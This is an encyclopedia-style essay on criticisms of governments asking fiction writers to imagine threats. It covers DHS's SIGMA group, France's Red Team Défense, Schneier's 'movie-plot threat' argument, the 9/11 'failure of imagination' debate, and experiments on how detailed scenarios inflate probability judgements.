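# Criticisms of using fiction to anticipate threats for governments

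## What governments ask of fiction writers, and the charges against it

Since the attacks of 11 September 2001, officials in several countries have asked novelists, screenwriters and science fiction authors to imagine attacks, wars and disasters that government analysts might miss. The requests range from a conversation at a conference to a programme lasting years. Supporters think that people who invent plots for a living can see past bureaucratic habits. Critics doubt that the resulting stories help anyone prepare, and some think they do harm.

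In May 2007 the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) invited a small group of writers, including the novelists Greg Bear, Larry Niven and Jerry Pournelle, to its science and technology conference in Washington. They belonged to SIGMA, a loose association of science fiction authors, most of whom had advanced degrees in science, engineering or medicine. According to Physics Today's *Science fiction writers bring creativity to DHS* (2007), the engineer and author Arlan Andrews founded SIGMA in 1992 while working in the White House science office, because he found no creativity among the officials there.

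Jay Cohen, the department's under secretary for science and technology, explained the invitation by pointing to the 9/11 Commission, the official inquiry into the attacks. He said many people blamed the attacks largely on a failure of imagination, and that he would not allow another such failure in his organisation. *Foresight-and Hindsight*, the chapter of the Commission's report on what had gone wrong, listed failures of imagination, policy, capabilities and management. It urged the government to find a way of "routinizing, even bureaucratizing, the exercise of imagination", and inviting novelists was an inexpensive way to try.

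The department asked for more than attack plots. According to the Department of Homeland Security's *Science and Technology for a Safer Nation* (2008), its office for high-risk projects wanted SIGMA to consider how new security technologies would affect society, how to deter and respond to terrorists, and how to plan for the aftermath of something like a "dirty" weapon on Wall Street. The writers' suggestions varied. They discussed ways to detect deep tunnels under the border and materials that could seal off a hallway in seconds. Mimi Hall (2007) reported in USA Today's *Sci-fi writers join war on terror* that Bear offered to introduce face-recognition researchers to film special-effects experts, and that three of the writers came up with a brain-scanning skullcap for bomb-sniffing dogs over a coffee break. In an interview with WNYC Studios, Andrews described a proposal by the novelist David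 Brin to revive neighbourhood civil defence, which involved hardly any technology.

Critics have tended to describe a narrower exercise than the department did. In *How Science Fiction Writers Can Help, or Hurt, Homeland Security*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2009) wrote that the department had hired the writers for a day to think of ways terrorists could attack America. By the department's account, the writers worked unpaid, and attacks were one item on a longer list.

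### Four forms of the practice

SIGMA's work for DHS was a closed brainstorm. Officials put problems to the writers, who talked them over, and the product was whatever the officials remembered or wrote down. The CIA did much the same with Hollywood writers after the 2001 attacks. This kind of brainstorm costs little, but it leaves outsiders almost nothing to examine.

Some government bodies commission written stories. The leading promoters of this form are August Cole and Peter W. Singer, two American authors who write such stories and advise military organisations on them. In *Thinking The Unthinkable With Useful Fiction*, they call it fictional intelligence (FICINT) or "useful fiction", meaning stories that combine research on trends with invented plots and aim to inform security planning. Their example from Britain is *Automated Valor*, which the British Army commissioned to explore land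 warfare twenty years ahead. It opens with a 24-year-old driving an infantry fighting vehicle under attack. In the United States, the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, a bipartisan body on cybersecurity strategy, replaced the usual preface to its 182-page report with a short story about a congressional staffer drafting legislation after a series of cyberattacks on Washington.

Cole and Singer set rules for the genre. The story takes place in the real world, every technology in it already exists or is in development, the timeline stays within a generation or two, and notes give the sources for its facts. They use these rules to distinguish their work from the CIA's brainstorming session with Hollywood writers, so part of the case against that session comes from people who sell a rival form. In their view, the Hollywood writers had no background in terrorism and produced film plots with little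 insight into real terrorist plots.

Officials sometimes use novels that no government requested. Cole and Singer wrote one such novel, *Ghost Fleet* (2015), about a future world war, and included research endnotes. More than 75 military and government organisations then invited them to give briefings on its lessons. Tom Clancy's thrillers reached officials without any briefing. Richard Clarke, the White House counterterrorism adviser before the September 11 attacks, told the 9/11 Commission that his concern about aircraft as weapons came more from Clancy's novels than from intelligence warnings. This use of fiction is the hardest to plan for because it depends on which novels officials happen to read.

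France chose the opposite approach, a long programme with a budget and a staff. Euronews reported in July 2019 that the French army wanted a "red team" of four or five writers to upset the assumptions behind its plans for future equipment. The defence ministry's innovation agency, the Agence de l'innovation de défense, launched Red Team Défense that year and showed its first work to the public in December 2020. Its director at the time, Emmanuel Chiva, explained the arrangement to a parliamentary inquiry, whose minutes are the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 28* (2021). Fayet and Férey (2023), in *Imagining Beyond the Imaginary*, a study for the French think tank Ifri, put the budget at more than two million euros and set out who does what:

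- The Red Team consists of science fiction authors, screenwriters and illustrators (about ten of them in 2021), who write the scenarios.
- The Blue Team comes from the ministry: the defence staff, the armaments directorate and the directorate for international relations and strategy. It steers the writers towards useful subjects and proposes responses to what they imagine.
- The Purple Team provides academic expertise.
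- The Black Team coordinates the project.

Fayet and Férey also mention a White Team for scientific advice. A Paris university, Université PSL, recruits and supervises the writers.

The scenarios cover the years 2030 to 2060. In *La Red Team Défense*, Roussié, Denis-Rémis and Colas (2022), who help to run the programme, justify the distance with the example of a nuclear missile submarine. Such a submarine takes more than twenty years to develop and then patrols for about thirty, so one conceived in 2022 will have to cope with the conflicts of the 2070s. The writers imagine 2060, and the ministry then works back to 2030 to ask which studies or projects it should start now. Cole and Singer would probably be uneasy about this, because forty years is the most their rule on timelines allows, and they think a story set further ahead drifts from science towards magic.

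Only part of the work is public. For the first season the Red Team proposed four themes and the ministry picked two, "massive asymmetry" and "a world of decoys". Writers with security clearance also work on secret themes, and the minister decides whether to declassify the results. By March 2023 the ministry had published six scenarios online and in two books, including one about a nation of floating cities, and kept others classified. The one concrete consequence that Chiva named came from a classified scenario. He told the inquiry that his agency was funding a study in response to a threat in it, but did not say which threat.

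The third season ended in June 2023, when the ministry presented two more scenarios at the Banque de France (Ministère des Armées, *Menaces du futur*, 2023). The Ministère des Armées' *Anticipation stratégique* (2024) then announced a successor, RADAR, a one-day event on 7 November 2024 at which students, executives, engineers and people from the arts would work through a dystopian scenario called "France Fiction 2034". The shorter horizon fits a complaint Fayet and Férey had heard inside the state, that 2030 to 2060 was too far off and French planners had neglected the next ten to fifteen years.

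The practice continues, although the two newest examples come from publishers rather than ministries. In February 2026 the American defence news site Defense One (2026) launched "Fictional Intelligence", a monthly column of short stories by Singer and Cole that grew out of their work for US military and national-security organisations. The Center for International Maritime Security, a private nonprofit, called for fiction the same year and published the results on its website over two weeks. In *Fiction Week 2026*, Filipoff (2026) lists twelve stories on future conflict and hopes they will help readers "gaze into the future".

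### What supporters promise

Supporters make at least four different promises, often in the same paragraph, and evidence for one of them does little for the others.

The most common promise is that fiction will widen officials' imagination. The French programme tries to enlarge the range of futures that the armed forces consider, and Roussié and colleagues are explicit that it does not try to estimate probabilities or reduce uncertainty. Florence Parly, the minister who launched it, told the writers, "Étonnez-nous !" (astonish us). On this account, a scenario succeeds if officials take seriously a possibility that they and their ordinary analysts had left out, even if nothing like it ever happens. To test this, somebody has to write down what the officials and analysts were already considering before the writers arrive.

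A separate claimed benefit is better communication, where the story only conveys existing research. Cole and Singer argue that busy people will finish a gripping novel but leave a white paper unread, and that emotion moves people to act when understanding alone does not. They compare the method to hiding spinach in a child's fruit smoothie. A fair test would give one group the story and another the same facts in plain prose, then compare what each group understood, remembered and did. It would also need to check whether what readers came to believe was true, because a story could convey a mistake just as effectively.

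Another use of fiction is to rehearse for a crisis. Pournelle asked a DHS official what laws the country would need on the day after terrorists had set off five to ten nuclear weapons at once. In the WNYC Studios interview, Andrews said the country should work this out now, without pressure or fear, and he thought the Patriot Act (the counterterrorism law that Congress passed in the weeks after the 2001 attacks) showed what happens otherwise. Thomas Gassilloud, the rapporteur of the French inquiry, similarly hoped that the Red Team would shorten the stunned paralysis when a crisis comes. A test of this benefit would compare how people with and without the preparation perform in an exercise or a real emergency.

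Supporters are least consistent about whether the fiction predicts the future. Cole and Singer write that FICINT can in some circumstances be "an act of prediction", yet Singer, introducing the 2026 column, said that the stories "are not predictions" but tools for better thinking. DHS officials justified inviting SIGMA by recalling that comic strips and science fiction had foreseen the mobile phone, although the department's spokesman conceded that the flying cars had never arrived. As his concession suggests, predictions should be judged by counting both hits and misses against a stated standard, because a list of hits alone would make almost any prolific author look prescient.

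Stopping an attack requires more than any of these. A government needs an actionable warning, which is one specific, credible and timely enough for an identifiable official to act differently because of it. The 9/11 Commission describes a scenario that fell short of this standard. In August 1999 the intelligence office of the US aviation regulator listed a "suicide hijacking operation" among the things Osama bin Laden's organisation might attempt, but judged it unlikely. Nobody turned the idea into a list of signs to look for, such as suspected terrorists learning to fly large jets. When the FBI arrested a suspicious student from a Minnesota flight school two years later, the news had no effect on warnings.

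### The charges

One criticism is that writers produce entertainment, supplying what a good plot needs, such as a clever villain and a spectacular target, and that officials mistake this for analysis. Cole and Singer make a version of this criticism about the Hollywood session.

One charge is that the exercise serves as public relations for the ministry. SFScope's *Sigma’s efforts now in a glossy document, presented at WorldCon* (2008) quotes Andrews himself welcoming SIGMA's appearance in the DHS report as "new publicity". Fayet and Férey, who think well of the French programme on the whole, also call it a marketing tool for the ministry, based on an interview at the innovation agency. Chiva told the inquiry that the contract with the authors allowed for films, books and comics. The scholar Eric Sangar, writing for the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), goes further. He found the project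 "more concerning at a closer look", worried about its effect on civil-military relations and democracy, and noted that critical debate about it was completely absent.

Schneier argues that dwelling on "movie-plot threats" makes people overestimate the danger. He uses the term for attack scenarios so specific that defending against them helps only if the guess about the attack is right.

More unsettling, a story may help to bring about what it describes. The sociologist Robert Merton, in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948), defined such a prophecy as a false definition of a situation that evokes new behaviour, which then makes the false conception come true. In his example, a rumour spreads that a sound bank is insolvent, depositors rush to withdraw their money, and the bank fails. The idea of a self-fulfilling narrative is slightly broader and covers any story that makes what it describes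 more likely because people, institutions or machines respond to it. The story need not be false at the start, and its author need not have claimed that it would come true. If a ministry armed itself against a rival after reading about a war with that rival, and the rival armed in reply, the story would have helped to make that war more likely.

Supporters hope for the reverse. Chiva wanted the scenarios to help officials avoid the situations in them. *The French army's Red Team program* calls this a bet on "dysperformativity" in its title, meaning roughly that telling the story should help to keep it from happening. A warning that succeeds in this way looks false afterwards, because people acted on it and prevented the event. Merton called this a suicidal prophecy. Such warnings are hard to score, since nothing happens whether the warning worked or was wrong. Telling the two apart requires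 a dated record of who changed what because of the story, and some reason to think that the event would otherwise have occurred.

Critics also say that nobody has kept such records or checked the results. Chiva promised in 2021 that his agency would evaluate the Red Team after its third season. Gizmodo quoted a Washington Post report that DHS could not name a gadget in development that a SIGMA novelist had inspired. Rolf Dietrich, the department's deputy director of research, answered that the writers helped managers think more broadly about their projects, especially about unintended consequences.

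## The argument that imagined plots are the wrong thing to defend against

Schneier (2005) criticized the focus on movie-plot threats in *Terrorists Don't Do Movie Plots*, two years before DHS invited SIGMA to its conference. He was writing about security spending in general, and complained that the United States kept guarding against one specific plot after another. Airports banned small blades because the September 11 hijackers had used them, and everyone had to take off their shoes because Richard Reid had tried to hide a bomb in his. After the London bombings of July 2005, guards began searching people on their way into American subways.

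He starts from the number of possible targets. Terrorists who want to kill a crowd can find one in a subway, a bus, a stadium, a school or a market. A country as large as the United States cannot guard them all, and money spent on one target helps only if the attackers choose it, so billions spent on subways are wasted if the terrorists bomb a bus. The spending may also just move the attack, because terrorists who see guards in the subway can go to a market instead.

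Schneier would therefore spend on measures that don't depend on guessing the plot correctly. Investigators who identify terrorists and cut off their funding stop them whatever they were planning, and emergency services save lives whatever has happened. His example in *Movie-Plot Threats in the Guardian* (2008) is the British group that planned in 2006 to blow up airliners with liquid explosives. Police caught them through intelligence and investigation before they got near an airport, and before airports started confiscating liquids. The same methods would have caught them if they had been planning to bomb a school.

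The 2008 essay states its premises starkly: the number of targets is infinite, the odds of an attack on any one of them are zero, and terrorists can switch targets without spending anything. These premises are not literally true. One reader objected in the comments that reconnaissance and forged documents cost money, and Schneier acknowledges in both essays that aircraft and a few symbolic places deserve special protection. The argument depends on how evenly attackers spread themselves over the possible plots and how easily they can move from one to another.

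Researchers who model security spending treat both as open questions. Bier (2005), in *Choosing What to Protect*, studies a defender who divides resources among several locations without knowing which of them the attacker prefers, and an attacker who sees the defences before choosing. Haphuriwat and Bier (2011), in *Trade-offs between target hardening and overarching protection*, model a choice almost identical to Schneier's and look for the conditions that favour each kind of spending. They include natural disasters as well as deliberate attacks, which matters for scenario writing in general because a hurricane, unlike an attacker, does not switch to a less protected city.

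### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose that attackers can choose among 100 equally likely plots and that a government has $100 million to spend. It can buy ten plot-specific defences at $10 million each. Each defence stops 90% of attacks of its own kind and no others. Alternatively, it can spend the whole sum on investigators, who stop 30% of attacks of every kind.

The attackers' plot is among the ten defended ones 10% of the time, so the specific defences stop 0.10 × 0.90 = 9% of attacks. The investigators stop 30%, even though each specific defence is three times as good at its own job. Changing one or two assumptions can reverse the result:

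| Assumption | Attacks stopped by plot-specific defences | Attacks stopped by investigators |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 9% | 30% |
| Attackers see the defences and switch plots for free | 0% | 30% |
| The ten defended plots carry half of the total probability | 45% | 30% |
| The same, but half of the attackers stopped this way switch and succeed | 22.5% | 30% |
| Each specific defence costs $1 million, so the budget covers all 100 plots | 90% | 30% |
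| Attackers work alone and tell nobody, so investigators stop only 5% | 9% | 5% |

With the original prices and no switching, the specific defences work better once the ten chosen plots carry more than a third of the total probability. So the argument depends heavily on how well somebody can guess the likely plots. This is a problem for the idea of hiring novelists to supply them. Novelists are supposed to think of things officials have missed, but the plots that everybody has missed are unlikely, as a group, to be the ones attackers favour.

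Counting attacks also hides differences in harm. Suppose that one of the ten defended plots is a nuclear bomb that would kill 100,000 people, while each of the other 99 plots would kill 100, and all are still equally likely. Without any defence, an attack would kill 1,099 people on average. The specific defences would prevent about 908 of those deaths, and the investigators about 330. Schneier's reasoning is strongest for attacks on crowds, which are numerous, similar and easy for attackers to swap for one another. It is much weaker for the few attacks that would be far worse than the rest and need rare materials, so a government could accept his argument about subways and still put radiation detectors in its ports.

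Schneier argues that plot-specific defences are popular mostly because they protect officials from blame. Voters also reward visible action. An official who protects the tunnel they are in charge of has done their job, even if the bomb goes off in a different one. After an attack on a chemical plant, the public will demand to know why nobody protected chemical plants, and will not accept that nobody knew the target. Commissioning scenarios probably makes this problem worse for a government, because its officials can then be blamed for ignoring a plot that was on file.

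### Whether 9/11 was a failure of imagination

Jay Cohen invited the SIGMA writers on the grounds that the government had failed to imagine the 2001 attacks. The executive summary of the 9/11 Commission's report, as excerpted on OnTheIssues, calls imagination "the most important failure". But its next sentence explains that leaders did not understand how grave the threat was, which is different from never having thought of the plot.

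The 9/11 Commission had good evidence for its finding that the government had failed to imagine the threat. Al-Qaeda and its affiliates had killed fewer than 50 Americans before September 2001. The last national intelligence estimate on terrorism before the attacks, a six-page update from 1997, mentioned bin Laden in only three sentences and did not name al-Qaeda. A week before the attacks, Richard Clarke, the White House counterterrorism coordinator, urged Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, to imagine the day after a strike, but even he wrote of hundreds of dead Americans rather than thousands.

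When the Commission recommended making imagination routine, it had in mind a procedure that intelligence agencies had developed after Pearl Harbor. Analysts think about how an enemy might launch a surprise attack, identify the signs that would precede the most dangerous versions, collect intelligence on those signs, and adopt defences or at least arrange for an earlier warning. The CIA's Counterterrorist Center did none of this for aircraft as weapons. The Commission believed that looking at the problem from the enemy's side would soon have shown that the plotters lacked a suicide operative able to fly a large jet. A novelist can help with the first step, but the other three are ordinary staff work that someone has to assign.

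Several people had thought of using a plane as a weapon before the attacks of September 11, 2001. Tom Clancy's *Debt of Honor* (1994) ends with an airline pilot crashing a jumbo jet into the Capitol. In 1995 an accomplice in a plot to bomb airliners over the Pacific told the Philippine authorities that the plotters had discussed flying a plane into CIA headquarters. In August 1998 American intelligence heard that a group of Libyans hoped to crash a plane into the World Trade Center, though nobody could corroborate the report. A Justice Department lawyer had also looked into the legal problems of shooting down a hijacked aircraft, apparently on their own initiative.

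Officials had also rehearsed versions of it. In 1998 Clarke ran a paper exercise in which terrorists seized a Learjet in Atlanta, loaded it with explosives and flew it towards Washington. The Pentagon's representatives said they could send up fighters but would need the president to say when the pilots could fire, and no mechanism existed for asking him. The exercise ended without a clear solution. In the two years before the attacks, the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), which guards the continent's airspace, ran drills with hijacked airliners as weapons. One of the imagined targets was the World Trade Center, according to a USA Today story reproduced in *Bush Administration's Misstatement of the Day*, from Rep. Schakowsky's office. Planners dropped another drill, with the Pentagon as the target, partly because they found it unrealistic. But NORAD's spokesmen said, according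 to The Week's *Eerie drills*, that the imagined planes took off from abroad, while the real ones were domestic flights.

Some people who should have thought of suicide hijackings did not. After an airliner crashed in 1996, a presidential commission on aviation security under Vice President Al Gore consulted experts inside and outside government, but its report did not mention suicide hijackings. Still, people in government had the idea several times, and the 9/11 Commission itself calls the possibility "imaginable, and imagined".

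Schneier blames the attacks on failures of central coordination and local control inside the FBI, together with some luck for the attackers. The Commission's chapter amply supports the point about coordination. The FBI's acting director learned only on September 11 that his agents had arrested the Minnesota flight student, though the director of the CIA had known for weeks. The National Security Agency had material in its database that would have identified the future hijacker Nawaf al-Hazmi, but it waited for another agency to ask. In March 2000, officials in Bangkok reported that Hazmi had flown to Los Angeles in January, and the Commission found no evidence that anyone told the FBI.

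The Commission thinks a more vivid sense of danger might have made people pass these things on, because nobody had set the warning system to look for them. Schneier thinks the problem lay elsewhere. I doubt the record can settle this, and the Commission is careful about it too. It does not believe that putting the two known operatives on a watchlist would have prevented the attacks by itself, and Clarke admitted that his own policy advice would not have done so even if the new administration had taken it at once. But the record does undermine the step from "a failure of imagination" to "ask writers for attack ideas", because the government already had attack ideas.

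### Which warnings officials act on

Roberta Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor* (1962) is the classic account of why warnings get lost. She asks how the United States could have been so unprepared for the 1941 attack when its intelligence services could read top-secret Japanese codes. She defines a signal as evidence that points to a particular enemy action, and noise as material that is irrelevant or points somewhere else. Signals are easy to pick out only after the event, because beforehand the same messages fit several interpretations.

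Invented plots could make this worse. Clarke told the 9/11 Commission that a warning about suicide hijackings would have been one more speculative theory among tens of thousands of warnings, and probably hundreds of thousands. More theories from novelists would not have helped anybody find the right one. But an analyst who has never considered a possibility will not recognise the evidence for it. The economist Thomas Schelling made this point in his foreword to Wohlstetter's book, where he worried less that officials would read signals poorly than that they would expect only a few familiar dangers. However, the same foreword, which SKMurphy's *Thomas Schelling on Strategic Surprise* (2018) quotes, also lists causes of surprise that stories would not prevent, such as procrastination, internal disagreement, and the contingency that "everyone assumes somebody else is taking care of".

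Erik Dahl, a scholar at the US Naval Postgraduate School, thinks this whole debate is about the wrong cases. People who study successful attacks always find overlooked clues, so they always conclude that somebody should have connected them. Dahl (2011), in *The Plots that Failed*, instead collected 176 failed plots against American targets between 1987 and October 2010. Police, intelligence officers or other outsiders stopped 128 of these, including 89 domestic plots. Informants, undercover agents or tips from the public played a part in stopping 66 of the 89, intercepted communications in eleven, and chance encounters with police in eight.

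In one of the cases, six men planned to attack the Fort Dix army base in New Jersey. In January 2006 they took a videotape of their weapons training to an electronics shop and asked for a DVD copy. The clerk watched it, told his managers the next day and called the police. The FBI placed two informants in the group and watched for 15 months, until two of the men tried to buy machine guns. The investigation began with the clerk's call, so no one had to imagine beforehand an attack by people who knew the base from delivering pizza there.

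Dahl acknowledges the main weakness of this evidence. He looked only at plots that failed, so he cannot say whether informants and tips were just as common in plots that succeeded. Using his count against scenario writing raises another problem, because his seven categories for domestic cases are all ways in which information or a suspect reached the authorities. None covers imaginative analysis, or a physical defence that discouraged somebody before a plot began. The count can therefore be evidence that informants matter a great deal, but not that imagination contributed nothing. Dahl's own conclusion is stronger. In *Preventing Terrorist Attacks*, a 2008 policy brief from the Belfer Center, he wrote that more imagination will not prevent future disasters.

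Dahl also disagrees in part with Schneier, who thinks the FBI failed to coordinate the information it had. Dahl expects that nobody has yet collected the intelligence needed to stop the next attack, and thinks reorganising the agencies won't produce it. He also thinks that even an actionable warning needs an official who is willing to listen. His example is New York in 1993, where the agencies that had missed the first bombing of the World Trade Center broke up a plot against the city's landmarks and tunnels a few months later. The bombing had pushed the police to look for similar groups, and their superiors to listen.

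The coronavirus pandemic fits this account well. In *Warnings Unheeded, Again*, Dahl (2020) points out that incoming officials of the Trump administration had taken part in an exercise about a global flu pandemic, and that in October 2019 the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and two partners had simulated the worldwide spread of a new coronavirus. The scenarios were accurate and well timed, but Dahl argues that leaders still lacked specific information in the first weeks and that President Trump was unwilling to act on what he knew.

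Nearly all of Dahl's data comes from terrorist plots, so his evidence applies better to some kinds of warning than to others. Small Wars Journal separates tactical surprise, where a government knows about the enemy but not about the particular attack, from strategic surprise, where events overtake it before it can build programmes, shift resources or find allies. Pearl Harbor and 9/11 were tactical surprises, and Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in 1990 was a strategic one. Informants are the natural remedy for tactical surprise, but they are no use to a French planner deciding what submarine to design for the 2070s. Even for military attacks, *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning*, published by the US Army War College, argues that clear warning has so often failed to arrive that commanders should have plans that do not depend on it.

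### Why detail makes a story convincing and less likely

The objections so far would apply even to a one-sentence plot. Stories have a further problem because they need details, and by the conjunction rule of probability, adding a detail can never make a plot more probable. "Terrorists attack a port" is at least as likely as "terrorists attack a port with a stolen drone on a public holiday", because every case of the second is also a case of the first.

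Each uncertain step added to a story makes the whole sequence less likely. Suppose a story has ten steps, each with an 80% chance of happening once the earlier ones have happened. Readers would find every step plausible, but the chance of the whole sequence is 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11%. With five steps it would be about 33%, and with ten steps at 90% each, about 35%. Yet the longer version usually feels more believable because its details supply motives and causes that link the events, and in experiments people often rate the detailed version as more likely.

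But critics can misuse this arithmetic. The 11% is the chance of one exact sequence, while a government mostly cares about the outcome. If five different ten-step stories all end in the same blackout, and no two of them could both come true, the chance of the blackout is about 54%. So an official would also be wrong to dismiss a danger because one story about it is improbable. The 80% must be the chance of each step given that the earlier ones have happened. If the steps tend to happen together, estimating them separately and multiplying gives too low an answer.

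Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI and rationality, extended the point about detail to fiction in general. He had noticed that people brought up *The Terminator* or *The Matrix* when the subject was advanced AI. His essay *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007), on the site Read the Sequences, argues that a story can't be a rational attempt at forecasting, however careful the author, because stories don't use probability distributions. A novelist has to settle details that a forecaster could leave unknown. Yudkowsky illustrates this with a parody in which a hero creeps through an alien spacecraft carrying a titanium sword with 30% probability and an iron crowbar with 20%.

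Yudkowsky thinks the greater harm comes earlier, in the choice of what to discuss. When a problem has a huge number of possible answers, most of the work is finding the few that deserve attention. He measures this in bits of evidence, each of which halves the remaining possibilities. If singling out one answer takes 100 bits, then after 98 only about four candidates are left, and checking those is the easy part. Someone who opens with "will it be like *The Matrix*?" has put one very specific candidate on the shortlist without any evidence. People then discuss who would win a war between humans and machines without ever asking whether there would be one.

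Yudkowsky also describes how people use a story as evidence even when nobody believes it. They treat the film as if it had happened on another planet, and reason from it as they would from a historical case. He caught himself doing this when somebody cited a character in a Vernor Vinge novel to show that brain implants would not add much to intelligence. He protested that the character had lost most of his hardware, then realised that he was arguing about a fictional character's injuries.

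His claim most relevant to governments is that borrowed fictions stop people from using their own imagination, the opposite of what supporters promise. His evidence is a set of conversations with people who had seen famous films for fun. A French general who reads a new scenario and must then respond to it with a team of colleagues is in a different position. I find the argument about shortlists convincing as a warning about procedure, and officials should probably write their own list of dangers before they read anyone's story.

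The philosopher Nick Bostrom had already described a related distortion in *Existential Risks* (2002). If films and novels shape our sense of which futures are realistic, he argues, we should expect to overestimate how likely the futures that make good stories are. He calls this the "good-story bias". Few films show humanity suddenly dying out without warning and without being replaced, because that would be no fun to watch, though it may be much more likely than human heroes defeating robot warriors.

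Schneier worries that dramatic plots make people overestimate the danger as a whole. Bostrom recommends giving less credence to dramatic possibilities and more to dull ones, but says this might raise the estimate of total existential risk. Both could be right about their own subject. Bostrom supposes that the bias towards dramatic possibilities exists and considers what would follow, and he concedes that the research on how people misjudge risks was ambiguous.

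### What a scenario can do without coming true

Supporters have a good reply to most of this criticism, which is that a scenario can be useful without being likely. Engineers, for example, test bridges with loads heavier than any lorry will carry. In a 1998 exercise, Clarke used an imagined plot to fly a Learjet full of explosives from Atlanta to Washington to ask what the Pentagon, the aviation regulator and the Secret Service would do about a hostile aircraft. No such attack ever took place, but they found that nobody had a way to get the president's orders to the pilots in time. That weakness would have mattered in almost any attack from the air. The conjunction rule is no objection here, because the exercise didn't depend on the plot being probable.

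This also makes NORAD's decision to drop the Pentagon drill as unrealistic look bad. Lack of realism is a fair criticism of a forecast, but a drill is a test, and it matters more whether it strains something that other emergencies would also strain.

The reply is stronger with several scenarios. Suppose writers produce ten very different disasters for one city, and officials ask what would have helped in each. A detector for one nerve agent helps in one, extra beds for burns patients help in four, and radios that let the police and fire service talk to each other help in nine. The city can buy the radios without guessing which disaster is coming. Schneier wants something close to this, since emergency response is on his own list. He has also conceded that brainstorming scenarios can lead to new insights, and he thought SIGMA's later work, helping people at a 2009 conference think differently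 about security, was a far better use of the writers than inventing attacks.

Much of the dispute depends on what officials buy after reading a story. If they buy a nerve-agent detector, Schneier's objection applies in full.

A measure can seem to work against many threats only because the imagined plots are alike. NORAD's planners varied the targets and the weapons, but the planes always came from overseas, and the planners assumed they would have time to identify the aircraft and send up fighters. More drills of the same kind would have made them more confident in a mistaken assumption. Bostrom's good-story bias makes such similarity likely when storytellers write the scenarios, since ten exciting plots may all be sudden attacks by a clever enemy. The radios would then help in nine of the ten, and nobody would notice that the city can't cope with a slow contamination of its water. One safeguard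 is to choose the measures first and then have different people, preferably including some who aren't storytellers, write new scenarios to test them.

A defence that helps in most scenarios can still do harm in another. The 9/11 Commission thought that seriously examining the suicide-hijacking scenario could have led to stronger cockpit doors, which would help against most kinds of hijacker but not against a pilot. Officials already had a likely example of that threat, since the most plausible explanation for a 1999 EgyptAir crash was that one of the plane's own pilots had flown it into the sea. In March 2015, a Germanwings co-pilot locked the captain out of the cockpit and crashed into a French mountainside, killing all 150 people on board.

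Someone also has to fix the weaknesses a test reveals. Clarke's exercise found the gap three years before the attacks, but nobody closed it. People running a programme who want credit for testing plans should be able to say what weakness each scenario exposed, who was responsible for fixing it, and when they fixed it.

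## Experiments on how stories change judgement

The claim that added detail makes a story feel more likely comes from laboratory psychology, and the experiment closest to government work used professional forecasters. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. Most were analysts in industry, universities or research institutes, and many had used scenarios in their work. Some estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983, while others estimated the probability that Russia would invade Poland and the superpowers would suspend relations.

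Forecasters who considered the suspension alone gave it an average probability of 0.14%. Those who considered it together with an invasion of Poland gave the combination 0.47%, more than three times as much. (Both figures are geometric means, which limit the effect of a few very high answers.) These estimates break the conjunction rule, because relations could also have been suspended for some other reason.

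The same forecasters put the probability of a 30% drop in American oil consumption at 0.22%, and the probability of that drop together with a dramatic rise in oil prices at 0.36%. Tversky and Kahneman suspected that this effect was smaller because anyone who thinks about a fall in consumption will think of prices anyway. If so, a story raises estimates most when it supplies a cause that its audience would have missed, and governments hire writers to supply such causes.

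Motives have a similar effect. Tversky and Kahneman told 171 students about a businessman who had been convicted of smuggling. The students then ranked the possible findings of a police investigation by likelihood. When one option was that he had killed an employee, 23% of the students thought it likelier than his being a drug addict. When the option was that he had killed an employee to stop him talking to the police, 50% did.

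The effect depends on the details being connected. In another problem, 58% of students thought a randomly chosen man was more likely to be over 55 and have had a heart attack than simply to have had a heart attack. The share fell to 29% when the question paired one man's heart attack with a different man's age. So a list of unrelated misfortunes should mislead people less than a plot in which one event leads to the next.

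### Whether the forecasters made a mistake

The Istanbul result can be read more charitably. No forecaster saw both questions, so those who read about Poland may have noticed a danger that the others missed. The two averages still can't both be right, but the error may have been the 0.14% from forecasters who hadn't thought of an invasion, while 0.47% was a sensible response to the danger. Neither event happened in 1983, but that is little help in choosing between two estimates below 1%.

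Other experiments make this reading less plausible as a general explanation. Tversky and Kahneman described Linda to 142 undergraduates as an outspoken philosophy graduate who cared about discrimination. They then asked whether it was more probable that she was a bank teller, or that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. The students could compare the two statements directly, and 85% chose the second.

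Participants may have taken "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who was not a feminist. To check, Tversky and Kahneman gave 75 students a version that said "whether or not she is active in the feminist movement", and 57% still rated the feminist bank teller as more likely. Gigerenzer (1991), a critic of this research, calls its findings "so-called biases", and researchers have long disputed what people understand by such questions. The dispute matters less for scenario writing than for the theory of rationality, because an official who hears "more probable" as "more fitting" will still come away from a good story with too high an estimate.

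Expertise in the subject does little to prevent this error. Tversky and Kahneman gave 103 internists short case histories and lists of symptoms. On average, 91% ranked a combination of a typical and an untypical symptom as more likely than the untypical symptom alone. Training in statistics helped more. In a rating version of the Linda problem, 36% of graduate students who had taken several statistics courses made the error, compared with 82% of undergraduates.

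### Imagining an event and then expecting it

The experiments described so far used one or two sentences of plot. In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, Carroll (1978) instead asked people to imagine an event themselves. Before the 1976 American presidential election, 97 undergraduates imagined either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined Carter winning thought he was more likely to win than those who imagined Ford winning did.

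Carroll then asked 93 undergraduates to imagine a good or a bad season for a college football team that had won the previous championship. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major bowl game, the reward for a successful team, but their predictions of the team's season record were no different. So the effect isn't automatic, and it may be weaker when people make a more exact forecast, though one football team is thin evidence for that.

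Carroll also asked some of the students to explain the event they had imagined, but this made no further difference. Carroll therefore attributed the effect to the availability heuristic, in which people judge how likely something is by how easily an example comes to mind. A student who has just pictured Carter winning can easily picture it again. Imagining can also change behaviour. Gregory and colleagues found in 1982 that homeowners who had imagined watching and enjoying cable television were more likely to subscribe when they got the chance.

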